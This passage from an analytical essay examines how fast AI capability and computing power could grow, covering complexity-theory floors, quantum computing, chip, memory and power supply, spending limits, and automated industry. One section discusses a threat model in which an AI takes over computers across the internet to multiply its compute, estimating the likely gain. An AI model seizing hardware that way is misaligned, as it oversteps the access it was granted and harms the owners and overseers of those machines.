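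The other calculation is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and runs in every mobile phone and MRI scanner. The standard method since 1965 has been the fast Fourier transform, which takes about N log N operations for N samples. In October, OpenAI found a very slightly faster method, though Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, calls it faster only "in some VERY theoretical sense". In November, OpenAI proved that the minimum number of operations grows as N times the square root of log N, apart from smaller factors. With a million samples, N log N comes to roughly 20 million operations (using base-2 logarithms) and the new minimum to roughly 4.5 million, so the best possible saving is four- or fivefold. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, expects the constant factors that the formula omits to make the saving even smaller.

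In both cases AI found a faster method, then proved within two months that almost no further improvement was possible. Sometimes the limit is obvious. An algorithm from November, whose main ideas came entirely from AI, finds the network with the lowest total weight connecting a set of points in time proportional to the size of the input. Since any method has to read the input, a better algorithm could be faster only by a constant factor.

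A minimum that experts believe in but haven't proved is much weaker evidence than a proven one. Before October 2026, the best method for multiplying two n-digit numbers took about n log n steps. Harvey, who helped find that method, writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026) that this was widely thought to be the minimum. The new algorithm is faster by a factor of (log n)^(2⁻¹⁸²), which is far too little to notice on any number people would actually multiply. But Harvey calls this an enormous improvement by the standards of the field, where earlier gains had been even smaller.

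These floors apply to computing exact answers for arbitrary inputs. They don't limit how efficiently a company can train an AI model, because the company can often avoid that task by training a smaller network, skipping parts of the calculation or using less precise numbers. Even with a perfect algorithm for multiplying matrices, we would not know how many matrices a model has to multiply to learn.

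### Problems on which extra computation buys little

For some tasks, the work rises so steeply with the size of the problem that even enormous computers barely help. The table gives the best known or usual method for each.

| Task | Growth in work | What ten times the computation buys |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform of a million samples | N log N | nearly nine times as many samples |
| Multiplying matrices by the ordinary method | n³ | matrices about twice as wide |
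| Subset Sum: choosing numbers that add up to a target | about 2^(n/2) | 6 or 7 more numbers |
| Travelling Salesman: finding the shortest tour of n cities | about 2^n | 3 more cities |

A trillion times the computation would allow only 40 more cities in the last row. Travelling Salesman and Subset Sum are NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose answers a computer can check quickly once someone supplies them, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class. A fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem would give a fast algorithm for all of NP. "Fast" here means the work grows as some fixed power of n, such as n², instead of exponentially.

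Nobody has proved that NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm, which would show that P ≠ NP. In October 2026, AI refuted a stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both published computer-checked proofs of an algebraic version, VP ≠ VNP, and Aaronson raised his confidence to 96 percent (Aaronson 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

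That hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. It held that the work must grow as 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is some constant. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) announced an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. The algorithm has no practical value, because it tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, as the computer scientist Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026). By Lloyd's estimate, the universe holds about 2³⁰⁰ bits. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the algorithm also doesn't speed up Travelling Salesman or Subset Sum, because rewriting those problems as 3-SAT adds too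 many variables.

The refutation is a reason for caution about how experts judge such limits. Two years earlier, Bill Gasarch had listed his reasons for believing that several problems had no faster algorithms, and he published the list unchanged in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). For two of the problems, his reasons were essentially other people's failure to find a faster algorithm and his own opinion. He had a better reason for thinking 3-SAT is hard, since a fast algorithm for it would solve every problem in NP. The October algorithm does not weaken that argument, because it is still far from fast in this sense.

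Approximate answers are often easier to find than exact ones, but not always. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find even slightly better approximations than current methods guarantee.

All these results concern the hardest cases of each problem. In practice, programs have found provably shortest tours through tens of thousands of points, because real maps have patterns they can exploit. In the late 1980s, computer scientists proved that deciding whether a network of only three artificial neurons can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP. Yet companies now routinely train networks with billions of weights. They don't need the best possible weights, and their data isn't designed to be difficult.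 NP-hardness would limit a highly intelligent machine only on tasks that demand exact answers to hard cases, such as breaking a well-designed cipher.

Chaos also limits prediction, because small errors in a chaotic system such as the atmosphere grow exponentially. Suppose forecast errors double every two days. Halving the distance between the points in a weather model takes about 16 times as much computation, because the model has twice as many points in each of three dimensions and needs time steps half as long. If this also halves the initial error, the forecast stays useful for two more days. A thousandfold increase in computation would then add about five days. The real gain would be smaller, since errors in small features such as storm clouds grow much faster, and a bigger computer doesn't measure today's weather any better. This helps explain why Thompson and colleagues found that exponential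 growth in hardware had brought only linear gains in weather prediction. Meteorologists generally put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks. A more intelligent forecaster could still be useful within that limit, for example by predicting average conditions or working out which places need better instruments.

Other questions need facts that nobody has yet observed. If two theories fit all existing data equally well, thought alone cannot show which is right. Reliable conclusions also often require a minimum number of observations. To show reliably that a drug reduces deaths from 10 percent to 9 percent, a standard trial needs about 27,000 patients and must follow them long enough for the deaths to occur. An AI could not get the same evidence from 100 patients by analysing their data more cleverly. It might design a better drug, whose larger effect would show up in a smaller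 trial, or find a blood test that predicts survival, though researchers would still need experiments to confirm that the blood test works.

### Whether learning human cognition is intractable

Some researchers have used complexity theory to argue that machine learning cannot produce human-level AI. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal proof that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". It concludes that any systems companies build in the near future are at best decoys.

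Their proof concerns a problem called AI-by-Learning. An engineer has free access to as many examples as needed of situations and how people behave in them. The task is to find a program, no longer than a given length, that produces human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. They prove that even on these seemingly generous terms, no practical method can do it, given standard assumptions in complexity theory. As the situations become more complex, the amount of computation required grows faster than any fixed power of their size.

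*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) replies that some learning problems are this hard, but disputes that learning human behaviour is one of them. The theorem covers methods that would have to work for every possible pattern of behaviour, including some that are practically impossible to learn. If people answered every question in a strong cipher, for example, no learner could do better than chance without breaking it. Actual human behaviour is one particular pattern, and it may be much easier to learn. Repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely, showing that this pattern is among the hard ones, and accounting for each learning system's built-in tendencies, which make some patterns easier for it to learn than others.

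The reply is convincing. The same reasoning would suggest that nobody could train large neural networks, since fitting even three neurons is hard in the worst case. Language models also predict human writing far better than chance, which is the kind of modest success that the theorem shows is hard to achieve for arbitrary behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that prediction is not cognition, and that present systems succeed only in limited situations. They may be right, but an intelligence explosion needs AI that is good at AI research, not a faithful copy of the human mind, and the theorem doesn't show how hard AI research is to learn.

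### Quantum computers and machines that need new physics

Quantum computers obey known physics, and for some problems they are much faster than ordinary computers. A quantum computer can hold a combination of all possible answers, each with a number called an amplitude that determines how likely that answer is to appear when someone reads the result. Reading it immediately would give a random answer, so the computer can't simply try every answer at once and pick the right one, as many people believe. A quantum algorithm first has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out while those of right answers reinforce one another. Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers does this very efficiently by exploiting a repeating pattern in arithmetic.

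Without such a pattern, the quantum speedup is limited. Grover's algorithm searches N possibilities in about √N steps, and computer scientists proved in the 1990s that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better on an unstructured search. A search that takes 2^n steps on an ordinary computer would therefore take about 2^(n/2) steps on a quantum one, which is still exponential in n.

Quantum steps are also likely to remain much slower than ordinary ones. If an ordinary computer needs 1,000 operations to test one possibility, the New Carlisle data centre could test about 2⁸⁴ possibilities in a year. A quantum computer making a million tests a second, far more than present machines can, could search about 2⁹⁰ in the same time, enough to handle six more true-or-false variables. Using ten such machines would make the search only about three times as fast, because the number of tests each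 machine needs would still grow with the square root of its share of the possibilities. Quantum computers might contribute more to AI by simulating molecules and materials, which could help engineers develop better chips.

Aaronson's *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005) surveys more exotic proposals for solving NP-hard problems quickly. Some use ordinary objects, such as soap films. If you dip two glass plates joined by pegs into soapy water, the film forms a short network connecting the pegs, and finding the shortest such network is NP-hard. But the film can settle into a network that is shorter than similar ones without being the shortest overall, and when Aaronson tried the experiment, the film did not always form the shortest network.

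Another proposal uses relativity. A traveller could leave a computer running on Earth, fly close to the speed of light and return after what was a few years for them but millions of years for the computer. Known physics allows this, but the traveller would need exponentially more energy to gain exponentially more computing time. The computer would also need enough energy to keep running.

Three other imagined machines would need physics that nobody has observed:

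- **Nonlinear quantum computers.** Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that the parts of a combined state evolve independently of one another. If the laws deviated from this even slightly, a computer might be able to amplify the tiny signal from a single correct answer among 2^n until it was easy to read. Experiments have found no such deviation.
- **Computers that use time travel.** A program could receive a proposed answer from its own future and check it. If the answer was right, the program would send it back unchanged, and otherwise it would send back the next one on the list. The only consistent history is one in which the program receives a correct answer, if there is one. This would require a path through space and time that leads back to its own past.
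- **Analog computers with unlimited precision.** A voltage or length that carried infinitely many digits could store and process unlimited information in one step. Thermal noise drowns out all but the first few digits of any real quantity, and Bekenstein's bound rules out unlimited storage in a finite space.

Aaronson suggests that physicists might come to treat the hardness of NP-complete problems as a principle similar to the second law of thermodynamics. If someone proposed a machine that solved these problems quickly, physicists would look for a resource requirement the proposal had overlooked before looking for new physics. This principle would be less secure than the second law because it depends on the unproven belief that P and NP differ. If they were equal and the algorithm were practical, an ordinary computer could solve these problems quickly.

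### What a tenfold increase in effective compute buys

Even if software has room to improve by 6 to 14 orders of magnitude, how capable AI could become also depends on how much capability each increase in effective compute brings. The best available measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so it adds about 15 points, nearly the whole gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

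If each of those 15 points raised AI researchers' productivity by 9 percent, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a tenfold increase in effective compute would make researchers roughly 3.6 times as productive. At 4 percent per point, they would be roughly 1.8 times as productive.

Extending the same line through another 6 to 14 orders of magnitude would add between 90 and 210 points. There is little reason to trust such a figure, because the index combines scores on existing benchmarks, which can't distinguish between models that answer nearly every question correctly. Measuring a model 200 points ahead would require tests that nobody has written, and no one knows what such a model could do. The figure of 4.5 points also depends on the assumption that better software helps as much as more computation does. Cunningham and colleagues considered an extreme formula in which a training run can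 be too small to benefit from a better algorithm. Under that formula, the gain would eventually fall to zero on a fixed stock of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving on AI research benchmarks, from the broader ones that most economically valuable work requires. Software progress could accelerate the narrow ones without doing the same for the broad ones. If models reached a hard ceiling on capability, software efficiency could keep accelerating after capability stopped improving.

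Extrapolation could also underestimate what AI will be able to do, because an index can rise steadily while the range of problems AI can solve changes suddenly. In the 55 years before 2024, mathematicians lowered the upper bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication only from 2.81 to about 2.371 and made almost no progress on the lower bound, but AI settled both bounds in two months.

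## How fast computing power can be acquired in today's economy

A developer can raise effective compute by improving its algorithms or by getting more chips, either by taking over existing ones or by waiting for factories to make new ones. It can take over existing chips within weeks, but there are only so many of them. The supply of new chips can grow for years, at a pace that depends on factories, power stations and money.

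### Taking a larger share of existing chips

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the computing power in operation. The five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half.

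A developer with a tenth of the world's AI chips could increase its own stock at most tenfold by taking over the rest. The world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a tenfold increase equals about two years of growth at that rate.

The leading developers are already increasing their share of the world's computing power. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because newer chips do more with each watt, its computing power roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's tripled in 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, two developers together start with 20 percent of the world's computing power, and these growth rates continue. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, they can grow only slightly faster than the world's supply.

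Renting is the quickest way to gain a larger share of computing power, because the chips are already installed. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent part of the Colossus 2 data centre and all of Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. But nobody else can use the chips Anthropic rents, and by May heavy demand had raised the hourly price of renting a GPU by about 30 percent.

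Companies also move chips between jobs internally, which is how the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding agents rose 100-fold. Because a share cannot exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less, and it cannot rise 100-fold again. Coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month, far faster than anyone can add chips. If agents were using a hypothetical 5 percent of research compute, their share could double only four more times.

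Reallocation can be very fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that new security rules restricted work on the company's Astra models in August 2026. Within a week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra fell by 59 percent and the number assigned to other models rose by 17 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. By then the research organization's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day its human staff worked. The company could quickly increase the agents' work by moving chips to them from experiments, but it would then test fewer of their ideas.

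Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, that an AI could gain hardware suddenly. Until it reaches a certain level of skill, it has only the computers its makers give it. Beyond that level, it might be able to take over computers across the internet, and its intelligence could jump.

How much an AI could multiply its compute by taking over other computers depends on the share of the world's compute it starts with. An AI in a small laboratory with a ten-thousandth of the total could in principle gain 10,000-fold. That starting point was a natural assumption in 2008, but the companies most likely to build such an AI now already have a large share, which limits the gain to roughly tenfold. The AI would also have to take most of the chips from a few large companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft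 and Oracle held about 71 percent of global AI compute at the end of 2025. These companies would probably notice if their paying customers lost access. Home computers are easier to break into, but their internet connections are far too slow for the constant exchange of data that a large training run needs.

Even so, a tenfold gain within days would be serious, because it would let an AI run ten times as many copies of itself at once.

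### How fast new supply is growing

The figure of 3.3-fold a year is an average that includes an early surge. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that chip companies added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, but only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. When additions grow by a steady factor, the total stock eventually grows by the same factor. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, as of November 2026. That rate is probably a better guide to the near future than 3.3-fold.

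Part of this growth comes from leading AI chips becoming about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. The rest, a factor of about 2.4 (3.3 divided by 1.4), has to come from more chips using more electricity. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency accounts for a little over a quarter of the growth. At the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, it accounts for about a third, and the power the chips use still has to rise almost 1.9-fold a year.

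Much of the growth in computing power has come from selling more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 32,000 H100s and closely related H200s in the last quarter of 2022 and 681,000 in the last quarter of 2024, a 21-fold increase with almost no change in the processor's design. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total computing power of those shipments doubled, so the average chip was about 20 percent more powerful.

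AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that the computing power of each year's new chips will rise 30-fold between 2023 and 2027. Factories would produce about eight times the area of chips, and each square centimetre would be about 3.6 times as powerful. The electricity demand of AI data centres would rise from 5 to 62 gigawatts, and yearly spending on them from $110 billion to $1 trillion. The forecast put the world's stock at the equivalent of 18 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million sold.

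Operations per second understate growth in the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends heavily on how fast memory supplies data and how fast chips exchange it. On a measure that includes both speeds, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when its total operations per second grew 2.6-fold. The software loop therefore benefits more than the growth in operations per second suggests, because the AI systems that do its research are agents.

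### Factories, packaging and memory

Even if AI made a breakthrough in chip design overnight, the new design would reach most of the world's compute only gradually, because factories need time to replace existing chips even after production starts. Forethought estimated in 2025 that factories would take about a year to make as many chips as already existed. At 2026 growth rates, it would take about nine months.

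Producing more chips than existing factories can make requires new factories, which take years to build. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. At that pace, a company that starts a similar factory at the end of 2026 can expect chips from it around 2030. Until then, the output of advanced chips depends mostly on factories that are already open or under construction.

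AI uses a small part of the world's chipmaking capacity, so there is some room to expand. AI 2027 forecast about 16 million H100-sized chips in 2026. At about 60 chips per standard silicon wafer, these would take about 270,000 wafers, and TSMC can process more than 16 million wafers a year. Only its newest production lines can make leading AI processors, but those lines also make chips for phones and laptops. TSMC could also reallocate more of that capacity to AI, but only until AI used all of it.

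After a processor is printed, a factory joins it to its memory on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC more than doubled its packaging capacity in 2024 and planned to double it again in 2025, but demand still exceeded supply. Packaging plants are easier to add than chip factories because the work can be done with less precise machines and in existing buildings. In 2024 TSMC bought an old display-panel factory in Taiwan for this purpose.

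Memory production is harder to expand. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the fast stacked memory that AI chips use, and each gigabyte takes about three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. By December 2025, Micron had sold its entire 2026 supply of stacked memory. The company also said it could meet only half to two-thirds of some important customers' overall demand for memory. It had started building a new factory in Idaho in 2023 and expected the first wafers in mid-2027. A shortage of memory limits AI agents in particular.

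### Electricity and local opposition

AI chips and the equipment around them draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If the figure is 30 gigawatts, AI uses a little under 1 percent of the world's electricity. Its use would have to double about seven times to equal all the electricity the world now generates. If it grew 1.9-fold a year, that would take less than eight years.

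New power supplies often take longer to arrive than new chips. American power projects completed in 2023 typically took almost five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In 2024 the utility Dominion warned that the largest new data centres in Virginia might wait up to seven years for a connection. Some companies avoid the queue by generating their own power, but the equipment is also scarce. GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, ended 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts of turbines. It planned to make about 20 gigawatts a year, so a new customer might wait four years.

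These delays have not yet stopped growth, because it is worth paying more for power that is available quickly. Electricity costs so much less than chips that paying double for it raises a company's total costs by only about a tenth. In 2024, xAI opened the first part of Colossus 1 after 122 days of work by using an existing factory building and bringing in mobile gas turbines. Since then, the computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI.

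Companies also need local permission to build data centres. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on restricting their construction. CNBC counted 41 of these measures in ten states. The news organization Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

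A local ban forces a developer to find another site, which may delay the project by months or years. It doesn't reduce chip production, and companies can move to other towns or countries. But about 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so state or national restrictions there would be much harder to avoid. Unlike a shortage of turbines, opposition may also get stronger as companies build more.

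### How long spending can keep growing

The size of the economy eventually limits exponential growth in spending. If the world spent 1 percent of its output on AI computing and doubled that share every year, the share would reach 64 percent after six years and 100 percent about eight months later.

Actual spending is already close to that starting point. Fitzgerald (2026) found in *Follow the CAPEX* that the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta passed $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year before. The four companies expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. In July, the data company FactSet put the figure for the large cloud companies at about $800 billion, including some leases and customers' advance payments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). Some of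 this money pays for warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, but other companies also buy AI chips. Epoch AI expected world spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, or almost 1 percent of world output.

The table starts from $1 trillion a year and holds world output constant at $120 trillion. The middle column roughly equals total world investment, including houses, roads and factories.

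| Yearly growth in spending | Years to 5% of world output | Years to 25% | Years to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold, the recent pace | 3.4 | 6.4 | 9.0 |
| 2-fold | 2.6 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| 3.1-fold | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

The last row shows how fast spending must grow to buy four times as much computing power each year, OpenAI's recent pace, if each dollar buys 30 percent more every year. OpenAI could grow that fast without world spending rising as quickly only because its share of the world's computing power was increasing.

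Companies would run short of money long before spending reached a quarter of world output. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the capital spending of five large cloud companies was about to exceed the cash from their operations. They can borrow more or sell shares, but only if lenders and investors expect the chips to earn back their cost. Cheaper chips would help for a while. Nvidia's gross profit has been around three-quarters of its revenue, so competition could cut chip prices a great deal without any technical progress.

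In late 2026, physical supply seemed to limit at least some companies more than money did. Microsoft lowered its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. The four companies' plans for the year also left at most about $225 billion for the fourth quarter, 7 percent more than they spent in the third, after a 22 percent rise between the second and third quarters. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, and companies often spend more than they planned.

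### What slower compute growth would do to AI progress

If growth in computing power slows, progress in AI may slow too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated by how much. They used Jones's equation for research, but with experimental compute instead of researchers as the only input. When compute grows steadily, software efficiency then grows r times as fast. A model's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency, which gives

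growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective training compute rises by 1 percent. If γ and r stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of time horizons. From 2019 to 2025, METR's time horizons doubled every seven months, and OpenAI's research and training compute grew at almost the same rate, so γ × (1 + r) was about 1.

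Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Developers trained the models within each family using nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizons rose in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, though the line flattened somewhat at the top. Most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

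They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute keeps growing at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. AI would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If AI had to complete tasks 80 percent of the time instead of half the time, it would reach the same milestone seven years later than the old trend implied. More distant milestones would be delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

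These dates already look too late. By November 2026, METR's time horizons were growing about tenfold a year. At the old ratio, compute would also have had to grow tenfold a year, but OpenAI's spending on it has been tripling each year, which buys roughly four times as much computing power. Companies may have moved more of their compute into research, and new training methods may have raised γ. AI labour may also have begun to speed up research. Whitfill and colleagues assume this does not happen, and say their model stops being accurate if a software explosion begins.

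The model therefore shows only how strongly progress would depend on new chips if experiments were the only bottleneck, not whether an intelligence explosion could continue on a fixed stock of chips. Even under that assumption, a slowdown in compute growth would cause less delay from today's starting point. Getting from METR's 27-hour horizon to a working month of about 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings, or a little over nine months at the recent pace. If the growth rate of compute halved immediately, the same progress would take about 19 months.

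### When AI pays for its own chips

More capable AI earns its developer more money, which can buy chips to make the next model more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this economic loop can operate in a single company or in a whole economy. It is plainly operating at the company level already. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The company spent about $3 billion on compute that quarter and was due to spend twice as much in the next. By the third quarter, its quarterly spending on compute was nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

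A single company can grow this way by outbidding others for chips. If every developer does the same, they mostly raise the price until factories can make more chips, as the rise in GPU rental prices shows. For the whole industry, the loop can run only as fast as new supply arrives. The loop also depends on expectations, because companies order chips and power years before they earn the revenue to pay for them. Strong expectations can speed it up, and a loss of confidence could stop it even while AI is still improving.

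The economic loop doesn't have to be strong enough to accelerate by itself. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive the condition under which several feedback loops accelerate together. The idea can be shown with two quantities, software efficiency A and the stock of computing power K:

dA/dt = A^0.8 × K^0.3

dK/dt = K^0.8 × A^0.3

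The exponents are illustrative. If A doubles while K stays fixed, software improves 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as fast. That is less than double, so A's percentage growth rate falls, and software progress alone would gradually slow down. The same is true of computing power alone. But if both double, each improves 2^1.1, or 2.14, times as fast, and both percentage growth rates rise, so the two loops together can sustain an acceleration that neither could alone. If the cross-effects were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the exponents would add up to only 0.9 and growth would slow.

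With more sectors and unequal effects, one can't simply add the exponents. The general method is to put them in a table that shows how strongly each quantity speeds up the growth of every other, and calculate the table's largest eigenvalue. Growth accelerates if this eigenvalue is above 1, the same threshold as for the growth exponent p in a single equation. In the example it is 1.1, so growth accelerates.

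Cunningham and colleagues apply this result to AI and get a sum of three terms:

software loop + loop through training compute and data + loop through research compute > 1

The first term, the software loop, is AI's contribution to better algorithms with hardware fixed. In the second, revenue pays for larger training runs and more data, and in the third, for more experiments and more AI researchers. The last two terms would be zero if AI had no effect on economic output. Estimating the sum requires measuring five responses that the software condition does not include, such as how much economic output rises when AI becomes more capable. Cunningham and colleagues left the economic loops out of their calculation, partly because they expect them to be slower. Their finding that AI progress has not been self-sustaining therefore applies only to the software loop. If the economic loops are strong,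 progress might be self-sustaining even with a software loop somewhat too weak to sustain it alone.

World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states that growth across the whole economy becomes explosive when each dollar spent on running AI models eventually returns more than a dollar of output. In an ordinary economy, returns fall as companies buy more machines for the same number of workers. AI can prevent this by doing the workers' tasks as well. Company accounts can't show whether the economy meets this condition. Anthropic's revenue is larger than its compute bill, but some of that revenue replaces money its customers would have spent elsewhere, and total revenue doesn't show how much output one more dollar of compute would add.

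In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Automating just 5 percent of the other work is enough because fully automated software research already comes close to the threshold for infinite growth in their model. Tasks that AI cannot yet do don't prevent this outcome as long as automation spreads fast enough.

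The six-year figure is less reliable than the condition because it assumes that trends in AI progress will continue. Lead times matter even more, because if a new chip factory takes three or four years to build, the part of the loop that requires new factories can complete only one or two rounds in six years. Any acceleration during that time would have to come mostly from software, better chip designs and fuller use of existing factories.

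## Growth through automated factories, sunlight and space

Building more chip factories takes time and trained workers, who cannot be manufactured. If robots did all the work, an industry could build its own workforce along with its other machines. Growth in computing power would then depend on how quickly that industry could copy itself, and later on how much energy it could capture.

### How fast an industry could copy itself

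*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) considers a capable robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour. It would do about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it would earn back its price in six weeks. The economy would take longer than that to double, because building more robots takes steel, motors, chips and electricity, and the mines, smelters and power stations that supply these would have to double too.

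Comparing what factories produce with what they cost gives a rough estimate of the doubling time. In 2022, American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, they would need about two years to produce as much value as their capital is worth. Today most of this output goes to consumers, because extra factories would stand idle without people to staff them.

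Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made a fuller calculation in a series of posts called *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He started with the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and added the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. He replaced the workers with robots and computing power but otherwise kept the production methods of 2017. He then used a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which this economy could grow if it reinvested everything.

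The table shows how the doubling time changed as he added each cost. In the middle column, factories run day and night but stop for maintenance, and in the last column they never stop.

| Costs included | With maintenance stops | Without stops |
|---|---|---|
| Machines only, with free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| + robots and computing power | 11 months | 7 months |
| + poorer ores and replacing fossil fuels | 12 months | 7 months |
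| + construction and delivery delays | 14 months | 9 months |
| + consumption by people | 26 months | 15 months |

Binder notes that other estimates that assume full automation also come out at about a year. The calculation is conservative in assuming no new technology beyond the robots and AI themselves, but it is generous in assuming that the economy already has the best mix of industries for growth. In that mix, which would take several years to reach, machinery would make up 17 percent of output, compared with 1 percent in the United States now. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years, then again in another two.

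Long construction times slow this growth only moderately. In a version of the model without the extra mining and energy costs, increasing the average delay for buildings from six months to two years lengthens the doubling time from 13 months to 17. Companies can compensate for a delay by starting more factories at once, but the number they need rises steeply as the delay grows. If output doubles every year and a factory takes three years to build, the factories under construction must have seven times the capacity of those already running.

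That would be especially hard for advanced chips. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* expected them to be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are too small a part of the economy's capital for that, and that the industry can make up for long lead times by expanding more. In his fastest-growing economy, data centres account for only half a percent of output. This is a good answer for the economy as a whole, but steel and robots could double every year while chip production lagged behind, and an intelligence explosion that depends on hardware needs many more chips.

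### Wartime factories, rats and solar panels

Wars show how fast factories have expanded when money was no obstacle. According to Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilized for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year after it mobilized. In the cases they consider most comparable, sudden demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Building an American synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing still took four years.

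Robot makers produced only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Denain and Rivière think that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, production of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Even ten million robots would equal only about 0.3 percent of the world's workforce. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. The world's current supply of precision gears would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. The production estimates assume that people manage the expansion and do the work, so they describe the period before robots build robots in large numbers.

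During that period, AI could also raise output by directing human workers. If it doubled the average worker's productivity, tripled firms' productivity through better organization, and doubled the number of people doing manual work, output would rise 12-fold. These factors are guesses, and the gain could happen only once because the supply of people would still be limited.

Living things copy themselves much faster than factories do. Some bacteria double in less than an hour, fruit flies can double in days, and rats can double in about six weeks. These examples show that complicated machinery can reproduce at these speeds, but they are weak evidence about how fast an industry that makes chips could grow. No animal makes chips, and as Binder points out, even algae that double every couple of hours can't generate electricity or carry it over long distances.

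Energy sets a firmer limit. Present solar panels take about a year to produce the energy used to make them, and only then can they help to build more panels. In an economy that ran on them, electricity would be the slowest sector to reproduce itself. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how much decades of engineering progress could shorten this delay.

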